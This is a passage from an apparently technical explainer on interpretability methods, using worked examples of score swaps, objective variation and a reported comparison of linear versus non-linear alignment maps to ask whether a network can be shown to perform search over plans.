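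**Swapping linked variables together.** A search model with E₁, E₂, E₃, S and w makes many more predictions than one with only S. For example, it predicts the effect of changing two scores at once, and it predicts that a swapped S overrides the scores. Testing these predictions can't rule out an alignment that does the computation itself, because the theorem about non-linear maps covers any number of variables and any combination of swaps. It can make parasite features harder to fit, because adding a fixed push doesn't reproduce a comparison between two scores.

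Suppose plan 1 goes left and plan 2 goes right, and a network turns left by a shortcut. Its steering direction is at −1, and it turns right if this rises above zero. A parasitic alignment measures how far plan 2 is ahead of plan 1 and adds k times the change in this lead to the steering direction. We swap both scores together in two pairs of inputs:

- In the first base, plan 1 leads by 1, and in the source, plan 2 leads by 1. The lead changes by 2 and the network should turn right, so 2k must be more than 1.
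- In the second base, plan 1 leads by 4, and in the source, it leads by 1. The lead changes by 3, but plan 1 still wins and the network should turn left, so 3k must be less than 1.

No value of k satisfies both conditions. A network that turned right whenever plan 2 had the higher score would pass both swaps. The test works because the scores vary widely even among inputs with the same winner. The theorem about parasite features limits this kind of spread. The test isn't conclusive, because a shortcut could favour left more strongly when plan 1 leads by more. It also doesn't help with a direction that records only which plan is ahead. For that case, we can vary plan 2's first action so that a fixed push to the right is sometimes wrong.

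**Varying the objective** can identify the network that picks the cheapest plan, even if every gain stays at 8. Let w be 1 in the base, with the same costs of 3, 5 and 6. In the source, let w be 3 and plan 1's cost be 2, so its score is 8 − 3 × 2 = 2. Swapping this score into the base gives scores of 2, 3 and 2, so search picks plan 2. In the network, the swap changes plan 1's cost to 2, which is still the lowest, so the network picks plan 1. Varying w doesn't help if an asterisk always marks the winner, and a flexible enough map can also fit the new predictions. A parasitic direction can also pass the test if it registers the winner under every value of w.

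If a map matches the stored-answer model's variables as well as the search model's, its success with search is little evidence that the network searches. Sutter and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on networks whose algorithm they controlled. The task was to decide whether at least one of the statements "A and B" and "B and C" is true, where each letter stands for whether a pair of inputs matches. One algorithm computes those two statements separately, and the other computes "B" and "A or C". They trained one network for each algorithm on swaps from that algorithm, using the method that had repaired the small AND network.

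With linear maps, the algorithm trained into each network reached an IIA of about 100% in the second layer. The alternative algorithm reached about 75% in one network and 65% in the other, where a site with no effect would score about 50%. With non-linear maps, the difference between the algorithms almost disappeared. So linear maps could distinguish the algorithms in these networks, while the non-linear maps were too flexible.

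We could do the same for search by training one network on swaps from the three-plan model and another on swaps from a model that stores only the answer. A useful alignment method should find separate scores only in the first network. The carry experiment showed why we should also test an absurd rule. If a map fits the rule "when plan 2 scores highest, take plan 3's first action" as easily as the sensible rule, which takes plan 2's first action, then its success with the sensible rule is poor evidence of search.

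These comparisons can expose all three problems, but only if we include the right rivals and choose inputs that distinguish them. Networks built to search may also store their scores more neatly than a network that learned to search by itself. A method that works on the built networks might then miss the scores in the network we want to understand, or match something else instead.
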